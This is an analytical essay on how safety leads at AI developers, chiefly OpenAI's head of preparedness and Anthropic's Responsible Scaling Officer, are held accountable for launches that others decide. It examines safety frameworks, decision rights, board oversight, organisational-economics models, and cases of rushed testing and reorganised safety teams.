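# Accountability without authority for AI safety leads

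## What safety leads do, and what they can be held accountable for

Several companies that build the most capable AI models employ a senior person whose job is to find out how dangerous a new model is before the public can use it. OpenAI has a head of preparedness. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintain. Here, "safety lead" means the senior employee whom a company names as responsible for the safety of its models, whatever the title. Some proposals would make this person answer personally for a catastrophic failure, but the person who measures the danger is often not the person who decides whether to launch.

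In a hypothetical case, a safety lead signs the assessment of a new model. Her team's tests suggest that the model could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. She advises delaying the launch because she thinks the filters meant to block such requests need six more weeks of testing. The chief executive reads her advice, judges the risk tolerable and launches on schedule. Four months later, somebody uses the model in an attack. When investigators ask who was in charge of safety, the company names her.

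Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, and the chief executive may even have made a reasonable bet on the evidence he had. But the investigators begin with the safety lead, because they are asking about safety, which is in her title, and the first document they find has her signature on it.

### How a model reaches release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. It describes the release process step by step. OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

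Staff first evaluate the model with automated tests, using scores set in advance to indicate when it may have reached a dangerous level of capability. They try to test a version that rarely refuses requests, at its strongest settings, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If these tests are inconclusive, the company can order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

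The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report has to list the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group then recommends deployment, asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes different conditions for release.

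All of this is advice. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk, and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a launch decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* of September 2024 described the committee as an independent one that company leadership briefs on the safety evaluations of major releases.

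Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the framework rules out deployment without further mitigation. How much this constrains OpenAI depends on who judges what is acceptable, and for deployment governance the company refers readers back to the appendix that gives the chief executive the final decision.

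A safety lead does most of her work in the first half of this process. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the duties included building threat models, running evaluations, setting risk thresholds and "determining when additional safeguards or deployment restrictions are required". Under the framework, "determining" means reaching a finding that the chief executive is free to reject, but someone who read only the job description, such as an investigator, could easily suppose that the head of preparedness decides whether a model ships.

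Other developers arrange the steps differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, provides for published Risk Reports that explain its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. In the later stages, the board and a separate trust can also be involved. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both must approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on its model adding little to existing risk.

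### Kinds of power

A decision right is a recognised power to make, block, delay or reverse a particular decision. People who ask whether a safety lead "has authority" can easily forget that the answer depends on the decision. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, cannot stop a launch, but it has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

The two decision rights that matter most for a safety lead are the hold and the veto. A hold lets the safety lead delay a training run or launch while someone else decides. A veto lets the safety lead block it, and no other executive can reverse that decision. An override occurs when a more senior person or body proceeds despite the safety lead's objection or hold. The safety lead in the invented case had neither a hold nor a veto, so the chief executive could override her by carrying on. If she could have imposed a hold until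 the board decided, the directors would have had to look at her evidence before the launch, and at least some of them would have shared in the choice. With a veto, she could have stopped the launch herself, and it would have been fair to ask her why she had not.

Economists who study organisations also separate formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A person can have much of one and little of the other. An adviser whom the chief executive nearly always follows has a good deal of real authority but no formal authority. An officer who holds a veto has formal authority, but she has little real authority if she expects to lose her job the day she uses it.

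So safety staff can still have influence when a framework gives them only an advisory role. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* that in 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the company's highest level of concern for cyber capabilities, it moved parts of its testing into more isolated environments and began to consider stricter limits on access. Evaluation findings evidently changed what the company did, but the leadership agreed to the changes. A safety lead's position is harder when the leadership disagrees.

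### Accountability and its consequences

A person is accountable for a decision or outcome when they have to explain it to someone who can impose a consequence. A safety lead can fairly be held accountable for whether her team tested the model competently, whether her report stated the results plainly, and whether she gave warning in time for anyone to act. If the safety lead in the invented case had left a bad result out of the assessment, it would be a poor defence to say that the chief executive made the decision, since he would have based it on her faulty evidence.

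Blaming her for the launch, however, would be scapegoating, which means blaming someone who could not have prevented a failure while the people who could have prevented it escape blame. In practice, blame for the evaluation and blame for the launch are hard to separate. After an accident, almost any evaluation looks inadequate because it did not lead anyone to prevent the accident, and a company that wants to protect its chief executive has a reason to describe a bad decision as a bad assessment.

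What a person stands to lose varies a great deal:

- Dismissal. The employer decides, which in many companies means the same chief executive who overrode the advice. It needs no court and no finding of fault.
- Loss of reputation. Nobody formally decides this. It can begin with the first news report and outlast an inquiry that clears the person.
- A civil suit. People who suffered harm, or shareholders who lost money, ask a court to make the individual pay. Even a defendant who wins may spend years on the case, and it matters whether the company or its insurer covers the cost.
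- A regulatory fine or ban. An authority with power over individuals takes money from the person or bars them from their profession. For a specialist with few other careers open, a ban may be the heavier penalty.
- Prosecution. The state charges the person with a crime, and a conviction can mean prison.

Personal liability is narrower than accountability. It means a legal or regulatory penalty that falls on an individual and not only on the company. A safety lead can be highly accountable without being personally liable if her employer can sack her and the press can ruin her reputation, but no court or regulator can penalise her. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 suggests a similar arrangement, at least on paper. It makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance with the Californian statute and the European code, and assigns that duty to no named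 officer. The law might still hold an individual liable, depending on legal tests that differ between countries and kinds of claim.

### Why the people who check usually do not decide

Large organisations had to decide where roles like this fit long before AI companies did. Many use the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. In the 2020 version, the first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who supply "expertise, support, monitoring and challenge". The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether the whole arrangement works, and answers to the board.

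A control function is a unit that checks the business without running it. A safety lead's evaluation work fits the second line well, but a lead whose team also builds the filters is doing first-line work on that part of the product and answers for it as any engineering manager would. The IIA allows people to hold both kinds of role.

One reason for the second line only to advise is to keep the first line responsible for managing risk. The IIA leaves that responsibility with the first line even where a risk officer reports directly to the board, as the law requires at some financial institutions. If risk staff made the decisions, product managers could come to treat risk as someone else's problem. Risk staff would also have to assess their own decisions, and an officer who has approved a launch has a stake in believing that it was safe. The IIA applies that reasoning strictly to internal auditors,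 who stay independent by keeping out of management decisions. It regards the second line as part of management, whatever the reporting lines, and does not claim the same independence for it.

Norman Marks, a governance and risk commentator, takes the advisory view further in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a response to a revision that the IIA published in July 2026. He holds that a risk function exists to support decisions, and he objects even to the idea that it sets policy, since management and often the board must approve whatever it proposes. He also points out that a company has very few risk managers and many people taking risks. He welcomes the revision's description of the second line as a change, though its four key words were already in the 2020 text.

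That last point is weaker at an AI company. In a bank, thousands of employees take small risks every day, and no risk department could approve each one. A developer's major model launches are few enough for senior people to consider individually, so a rule that the safety lead must agree to each would at least be workable. The argument from ownership applies better, because a chief executive who needs the safety lead's consent might well stop thinking about safety and wait for her answer.

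The third line, internal audit, may be weak as well. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which applied the model to AI companies, found that most big technology firms had internal audit teams but that these often neglected AI's risks to society, and it urged research labs to "bring internal audit to AI". An auditor who had reviewed a safety lead's work before the accident could later confirm that the tests were sound and that her warning reached the chief executive. Without an auditor, she may have to rely mainly on her own account to defend herself.

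### Two questions

For any launch, it helps to ask who will have to answer if it goes wrong and who could have stopped it. In the invented case, the safety lead will have to answer, but the chief executive and the board could have stopped the launch. She could have put pressure on them by resigning or going to the press, but the launch could still have gone ahead.

Accountability and authority both vary by degree, but dividing each into high and low gives four combinations, shown here with a typical office for each.

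| | High authority over the launch | Low authority over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| **High accountability** | A chief executive whom the board can dismiss, and would dismiss, over a reckless launch | A safety lead who signs the assessment and can only advise |
| **Low accountability** | A founder who runs the company and controls enough votes that the board cannot remove him | An outside expert who gives an opinion when the company asks for one |

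The two chief executives on the left may have identical powers on paper. They differ in whether anyone above them is able and willing to act, so the same person can move from the upper box to the lower one as a board weakens. A safety lead can be in two boxes at once. She may have full control over the content of her own assessment, in which case high accountability for it is fair. For the launch, she is in the upper right box, and an investigator who has only her signature to go on may not notice the difference.

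## Decision rights in AI companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework consists mostly of thresholds, tests and safeguards. The rules about who decides take up a few paragraphs, often near the end, and a single verb in them can determine whether a safety lead's objection stops anything.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

One way to rank the powers in these documents is to ask what happens when the person who holds one objects.

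1. Being informed. She learns of the decision, sometimes after someone else has made it. Her objection has no place in the process.
2. Advising. She gives an opinion, and the decision-maker can ignore it without replying.
3. Recommending. Her opinion is a formal step, so someone has to accept or reject it and will normally leave a record of doing so.
4. Approving jointly. The decision needs her agreement as well as someone else's.
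5. Holding. Her objection delays the training run or launch.
6. Vetoing. Her objection ends the matter.

Joint approval is hard to rank. If a launch truly needs two signatures, either signatory can block it, so joint approval is equivalent to a veto. It ranks below a hold here because it usually depends on details that frameworks leave out, such as who breaks a tie and whether one signatory can replace the other. A hold takes effect the day the officer uses it, although someone else eventually makes the final decision.

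### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since the first version of its policy in 2023, according to GovAI. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the RSO shared the "ultimate determination", and the RSO's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The RSO's formal power over a launch is much the same in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

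The current procedure centres on the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The company's experts draft it, other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders are usually asked to comment. The report and feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Ordinarily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, only learn of the decision afterwards, when the chief executive and the RSO "promptly" share it.

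The RSO also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of noncompliance, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. On paper, this post is stronger than any that OpenAI's framework creates for its safety staff.

The RSO's power of approval is slightly weaker for models launched between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the five-step approval procedure applies to Risk Reports. For a launch between reports, the RSO's consent rests on her general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant.

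### When the two signatories disagree

Suppose that the chief executive wants to launch and the RSO refuses to approve. The policy has no rule for this.

The most natural reading is that a joint determination requires both people to agree, so the RSO can block a launch unless the chief executive persuades her. But the RSO is also the chief executive's subordinate, and when the two disagree, companies ordinarily let the chief executive decide. The RSO has authority to interpret the policy, but it would be odd for her to use it to settle a dispute about her own powers in her own favour, and the chief executive could ask the board to change the text. The process for changing the text has the same gap. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes together and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, but nothing covers a change that only one of them wants.

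About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That reviewer could notice a missing approval, but would find it much harder to tell if the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a model because she thought it would ship anyway.

Rules on appointment matter even more, but the policy has none. It describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" without saying who designates her, for how long, or who can dismiss her. Nor does it require the consent of the board or another independent body to remove her. If the chief executive makes this appointment as he makes other senior ones, he could replace a reluctant RSO and get her successor's approval the next day. He might well hesitate, since employees and directors would notice and draw conclusions, but then his concern for his reputation, much more than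 the policy, would protect the RSO's decision right.

The RSO's only power to act alone is to force a full external review of some Risk Reports, even if the chief executive does not want one. Anthropic must obtain this review when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can judge that the redactions go that far. The RSO cannot use the review to delay a launch. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, after the two signatories have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

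The company itself determines whether a model counts as highly capable. A model does if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, part of which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, the duty to obtain a review depends on the models in the report, so it matters a good deal who classifies them.

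Such a judgment can be close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data when it examined Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

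### The board, the trust and the founders

Anthropic's board and trust must both approve the Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its models add little to a high, industry-wide danger. In those cases, each body can veto the report.

Whether the situation arises depends on how the company describes its own reasoning. A chief executive and an RSO who sincerely judge the absolute risk to be low never need to ask, even if they have talked themselves into that judgment. The main safeguard against this is that Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who may recognise a strained argument. Until July 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to sharing the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because it expected some material to be too sensitive to circulate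 so widely in a growing company.

On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) also records two new powers for the trust from April: it can request an external review, and the reviewers need its approval. Neither power can stop a launch. The trust's strongest power is over the directors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five trustees with no financial stake who can elect and remove a majority of the board. Directors can instruct or replace a chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it. But trustees who object to a launch would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the model would probably be released before they could do so.

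The seven co-founders are the other centre of power. Through a jointly owned company, they will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*). In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

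### A co-founder as safety officer

The July 2026 policy does not name the RSO. In October 2024 Anthropic moved the post from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a November statement in which McCandlish writes that he leads much of the company's safety work, though that is not the same as being the RSO.

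A co-founder is probably better able to refuse than anyone Anthropic could hire, because his position gives him authority that the text of the policy could not. He belongs to the small group that controls the shareholder vote, and he is the chief executive's peer in a way that an employee is not. A chief executive would therefore find it hard to push him aside if he objected.

A co-founder lacks distance from the plans he is supposed to check, because he has spent years building the company with the person who makes them and his fortune depends on the same launches. A recruit from outside might judge the evidence more impartially, but she would be much easier to dismiss. It is not obvious which of the two would stop more bad launches. However, it is fairer to hold the co-founder accountable for the release of a dangerous model, because he has a good deal of power over what the company does.

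The co-founder holds that authority personally. When he leaves the post, a successor from outside will have the same written duties but not his votes, so anyone who judged the post by how it worked under him would expect too much of her.

The policy covers misconduct by the RSO. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, and they can choose a recipient who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who complained from retaliation, update the board every quarter, and notify it promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

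The policy has no matching provision for a chief executive who ignores the RSO. The RSO could presumably file a report like any other employee, because a launch without the required approval would breach the policy. The report would reach the board, but possibly weeks after the launch.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Rules can strengthen a safety lead even when she has no veto. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In version 2.2, it still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Under that rule, a Responsible Scaling Officer who found the safeguards inadequate had to show that a condition was unmet rather than win an argument about costs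 and benefits. A chief executive who carried on anyway would have been breaking the company's public commitment.

Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

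Two narrower commitments to delay remain. One applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

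An RSO would struggle to use either condition. Both depend on facts about rival companies' unreleased models and private safety work, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. The first may seldom apply, since chief executive Dario Amodei has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The policy also doesn't assign anyone to judge whether the conditions hold.

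The RSO lost less than it might appear. The old commitment took effect only after the chief executive and the RSO found that a model had crossed a threshold, and it protected the RSO less as that finding became more a matter of opinion. In February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for automated research, it admitted that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

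Critics still see the change as a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among the ways the company falls short of its image, and that Amodei answered by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. In April 2026 the company also added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

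Anthropic has since used that freedom. In December 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. He called the six-week delay substantial given how close the competition is, and said no incident had prompted it. This is decent evidence that the chief executive will sometimes slow down by choice, but testing the RSO's power would require a case in which the RSO wanted a delay and the chief executive didn't.

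### A recommendation at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive can reject any recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 does give the group final approval of the company's threat models, which describe how a given capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI derives its thresholds from these models, so the group has more influence over which capabilities count as dangerous than over how the company responds to them.

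Unless the chief executive chooses the head of preparedness as his designee, she at most shares in making the recommendation, which gives her much less authority than joint approval would.

OpenAI's framework contains one rule that is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in one of the tracked categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This applies regardless of what rivals do. However, the rule does not specify who can order the halt, so OpenAI's leadership decides when the rule applies and how much work it covers.

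OpenAI came close to a test of this in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. The response was substantial but selective. A strict reader might have expected all development of the model to stop, since OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 governance framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A more generous reader could reply that the rule requires a halt only until the company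 has specified adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI was specifying them.

During the same weeks, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dated in large part from 2023. That may be a good reason to revise it, but it also means that the text a safety lead relies on can change just as it begins to bind, and that the people changing it are the ones it binds.

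Some staff evidently can stop work in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people whose training runs fell short of the new requirements were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met them. But this hold applied to teams that have to meet a standard the leadership supports, and it is not good evidence that Glaese could hold a launch that the chief executive had decided on.

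OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a public explanation from November 2026, states that determinations about risk "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight. If "may" is meant literally, the group's recommendation has become optional, and its power has moved from recommending towards advising. However, an explanatory web page is a weak guide to internal procedure, and the wording might not reflect such a change.

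### The committee that can delay a release

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its four leaders, with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

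This power to hold belongs to directors who do not work for the chief executive. It is hard to establish how often they have used it. Two executives, Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, explained the pauses of August 2026 to the press, which leaves open whether the committee had pressed for any of them. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is equally unclear whether the committee pressed for that delay. Outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that gets its way in private, after which the company announces the delay as its own idea, from one that goes years without objecting to anything.

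In practice, a head of preparedness needs to be able to reach the committee before a launch. The company's leadership briefs the directors, so they may hear about her objection from the people who have just rejected it. The directors can demand more information, but they have to know that there is something to ask for. The right to speak to the committee without the chief executive present would help her more than a more senior title.

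The governance framework of May 2026 may give a safety lead further grounds for objecting. OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks includes reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arose after launch, she could cite the company's own justification. The governance framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a small fraction of the older *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm. She could therefore use this legal document to object to a danger too small for the *Preparedness Framework* to cover.

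### Who holds the final decision

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all four among the nine developers whose policies include capability thresholds and the eleven with measures to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. A company can have all these tests and protections without naming a person who must agree to a launch. xAI is unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark can help a safety lead, because a failed test is harder to argue with than her judgment, but it also means the important decision is made earlier, by whoever chooses the benchmark and sets the passing score.

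Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies best known for creating safety posts, compare as follows.

| | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025 and committee rules of 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the assessment | In-house experts | Staff who run the evaluations |
| Advises or recommends | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Makes the final decision | Chief executive and RSO jointly; the board and the trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee |
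| Can hold a launch | Nobody named | Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board |
| Can override the chief executive | Board, through its general power over management | Board, which can reverse a launch decision |
| Is informed | Board and trust, after approval; at least 200 employees receive the full report | Safety and Security Committee, through briefings by leadership |
| Safety officer's strongest power over a launch | Joint approval | A share in a recommendation |
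| If the chief executive and the safety officer disagree | No rule | The chief executive's decision stands |

At both companies, the chief executive takes part in the final decision and the safety officer has no explicit hold or veto. OpenAI has the clearer way to stop a launch, but that power belongs to its directors. Anthropic gives its officer more power, which also leaves her more exposed if a launch goes wrong. OpenAI's head of preparedness could show investigators that the framework assigned the decision to someone else. Anthropic's RSO would have to explain her own approval. If she approved because she expected the chief executive to replace her otherwise, she could cite nothing in the policy to prove that she had no real choice.

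## How a safety lead's objection loses its force

Even with a written safety framework, how often a safety lead gets her way depends a good deal on who understands the evidence and whether she gets the chance to object.

### Information and the right to decide

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who has the formal right to decide and a subordinate who may know more. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. Each then puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth.

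If the boss learns the facts, he picks the project he likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate learns them, she recommends her own favourite and the boss accepts it, because he would probably do worse by choosing for himself. She then has real authority, even though he could have refused. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

In the simplest version, the boss's favourite project is worth B to him and the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to him unless it is the same one. Let E be the chance that the boss becomes informed, e the chance that the subordinate does, and α the chance that they prefer the same project. Before subtracting the cost of his own effort, the boss can expect

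E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

He gets the full value whenever he is informed. Otherwise he gets it only if she is informed and happens to want what he would have wanted.

Suppose a safety lead understands the evidence on 90% of launches, and that she and the chief executive would agree on 60% of them if both knew the facts. The table compares a chief executive who rarely studies the evidence with one who usually does.

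| | Chief executive informed 20% of the time | Chief executive informed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| He follows her recommendation because he knows too little to judge | 72% | 9% |
| He decides on his own knowledge | 20% | 90% |
| Neither knows enough, and nothing happens | 8% | 1% |
| He knowingly overrules her (part of the 20% or 90% above) | 7.2% | 32.4% |

Her formal powers are the same in both columns. If his favourite option is worth 100, he would lose 7.2 in the left column and 32.4 in the right by giving her the final say, assuming neither changes how hard they work. These figures match the bottom row because the formal right only matters when both are informed and disagree.

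Bosses in the model investigate harder when they have more at stake and when they trust the subordinate's preferences less. A chief executive will therefore study a flagship launch far more closely than a minor update, so a safety lead is likely to have the least real authority over the launches that matter most. Even if she has had her way on a dozen small releases, she may have little idea what will happen when she objects to a big one.

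The prospect of being overruled also affects what a safety lead does beforehand. In the model, a subordinate who expects the boss to make the decision puts less effort into finding out the facts. If their goals differ enough, she also does better by keeping quiet about what she already knows, because sharing it would help him investigate and overrule her. A subordinate with the final say never has that reason for silence in the basic model, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in every extension. A safety lead would be failing at her job if she hid test results, but she might state her conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows and leave out uncertainties that her boss could use against it.

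The model fits an AI company badly in one respect. In the model, the subordinate proposes a project, and if nobody knows anything, nothing happens. At an AI company, the product team usually proposes the launch, often with a date attached, and the safety lead objects to it. A chief executive who doesn't understand the evidence may accept the product team's plan. Urgency makes this worse for the safety lead, because the model's boss is more likely to approve whatever is proposed to him when time is short, and the launch is the proposal in front of the chief executive shortly before a launch date.

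Open overruling may also be rare because subordinates don't push for recommendations they expect to be rejected. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone measuring real authority by counting overruled recommendations has to correct for this self-censorship. Most of the public cases at OpenAI concern objections that lacked evidence or never reached the decision-maker.

### Too little time to test

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before OpenAI launched it in May 2024. That July, OpenAI told *The Washington Post* that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

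Nine days may be enough to run automated tests, but it is hardly enough for slower work, such as studying human subjects or repeating a test that gave a strange result. A safety lead who runs out of time can say only that she doesn't know whether the model is safe, and a chief executive with a launch date can easily treat "we haven't found a problem" as permission to launch. If a problem surfaces later, the safety lead will answer for the testing even if somebody else chose the schedule.

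The pressure has probably grown since then. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a July 2026 memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026).

### Releases that bypass review

A safety lead also needs a chance to object. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his technology chief, Mira Murati, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. It may have been an honest misunderstanding. But if Murati had simply believed Altman,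 the reviewers' opinion of the model would have been irrelevant.

The other case involved Microsoft's Bing. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* a claim by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested Bing in India with an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some small tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

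These disputes were about scope. A reviewer is easier to defeat on scope than in the review itself, because nobody has to answer her evidence and she may not learn of the release until afterwards. The Safety Advisory Group now has the final say on ambiguous cases, which helps somewhat, but someone still has to notice that a case is ambiguous and bring it to the group.

### Resources that don't arrive

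In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to that share and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike with a general defence of the company's approach to safety.

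Whether OpenAI broke its promise is debatable. The team existed for less than one of the four years the promise covered, and a company could in principle deliver most of the computing power towards the end. But because the pledge had no annual schedule, the team had little to point to when a request was refused. Refusing a request is also much less conspicuous than overruling a safety finding, because the experiment that might have produced the finding doesn't take place and no one can say what it would have found.

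### Reorganisations at OpenAI

A safety lead can lose influence when her company moves her team or puts someone new between her and the chief executive, even if no one has refuted her objections. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes how OpenAI has repeatedly changed its safety organisation.

| Date | Change | What became of the people and work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team | Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, had left |
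| October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for human-level AI | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; staff moved to other teams, and the chief economist took over its economic research |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
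| Late July 2026 | OpenAI split up the Preparedness team, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff took charge of separate areas of risk |

The July merger put the safety teams under Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to her. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

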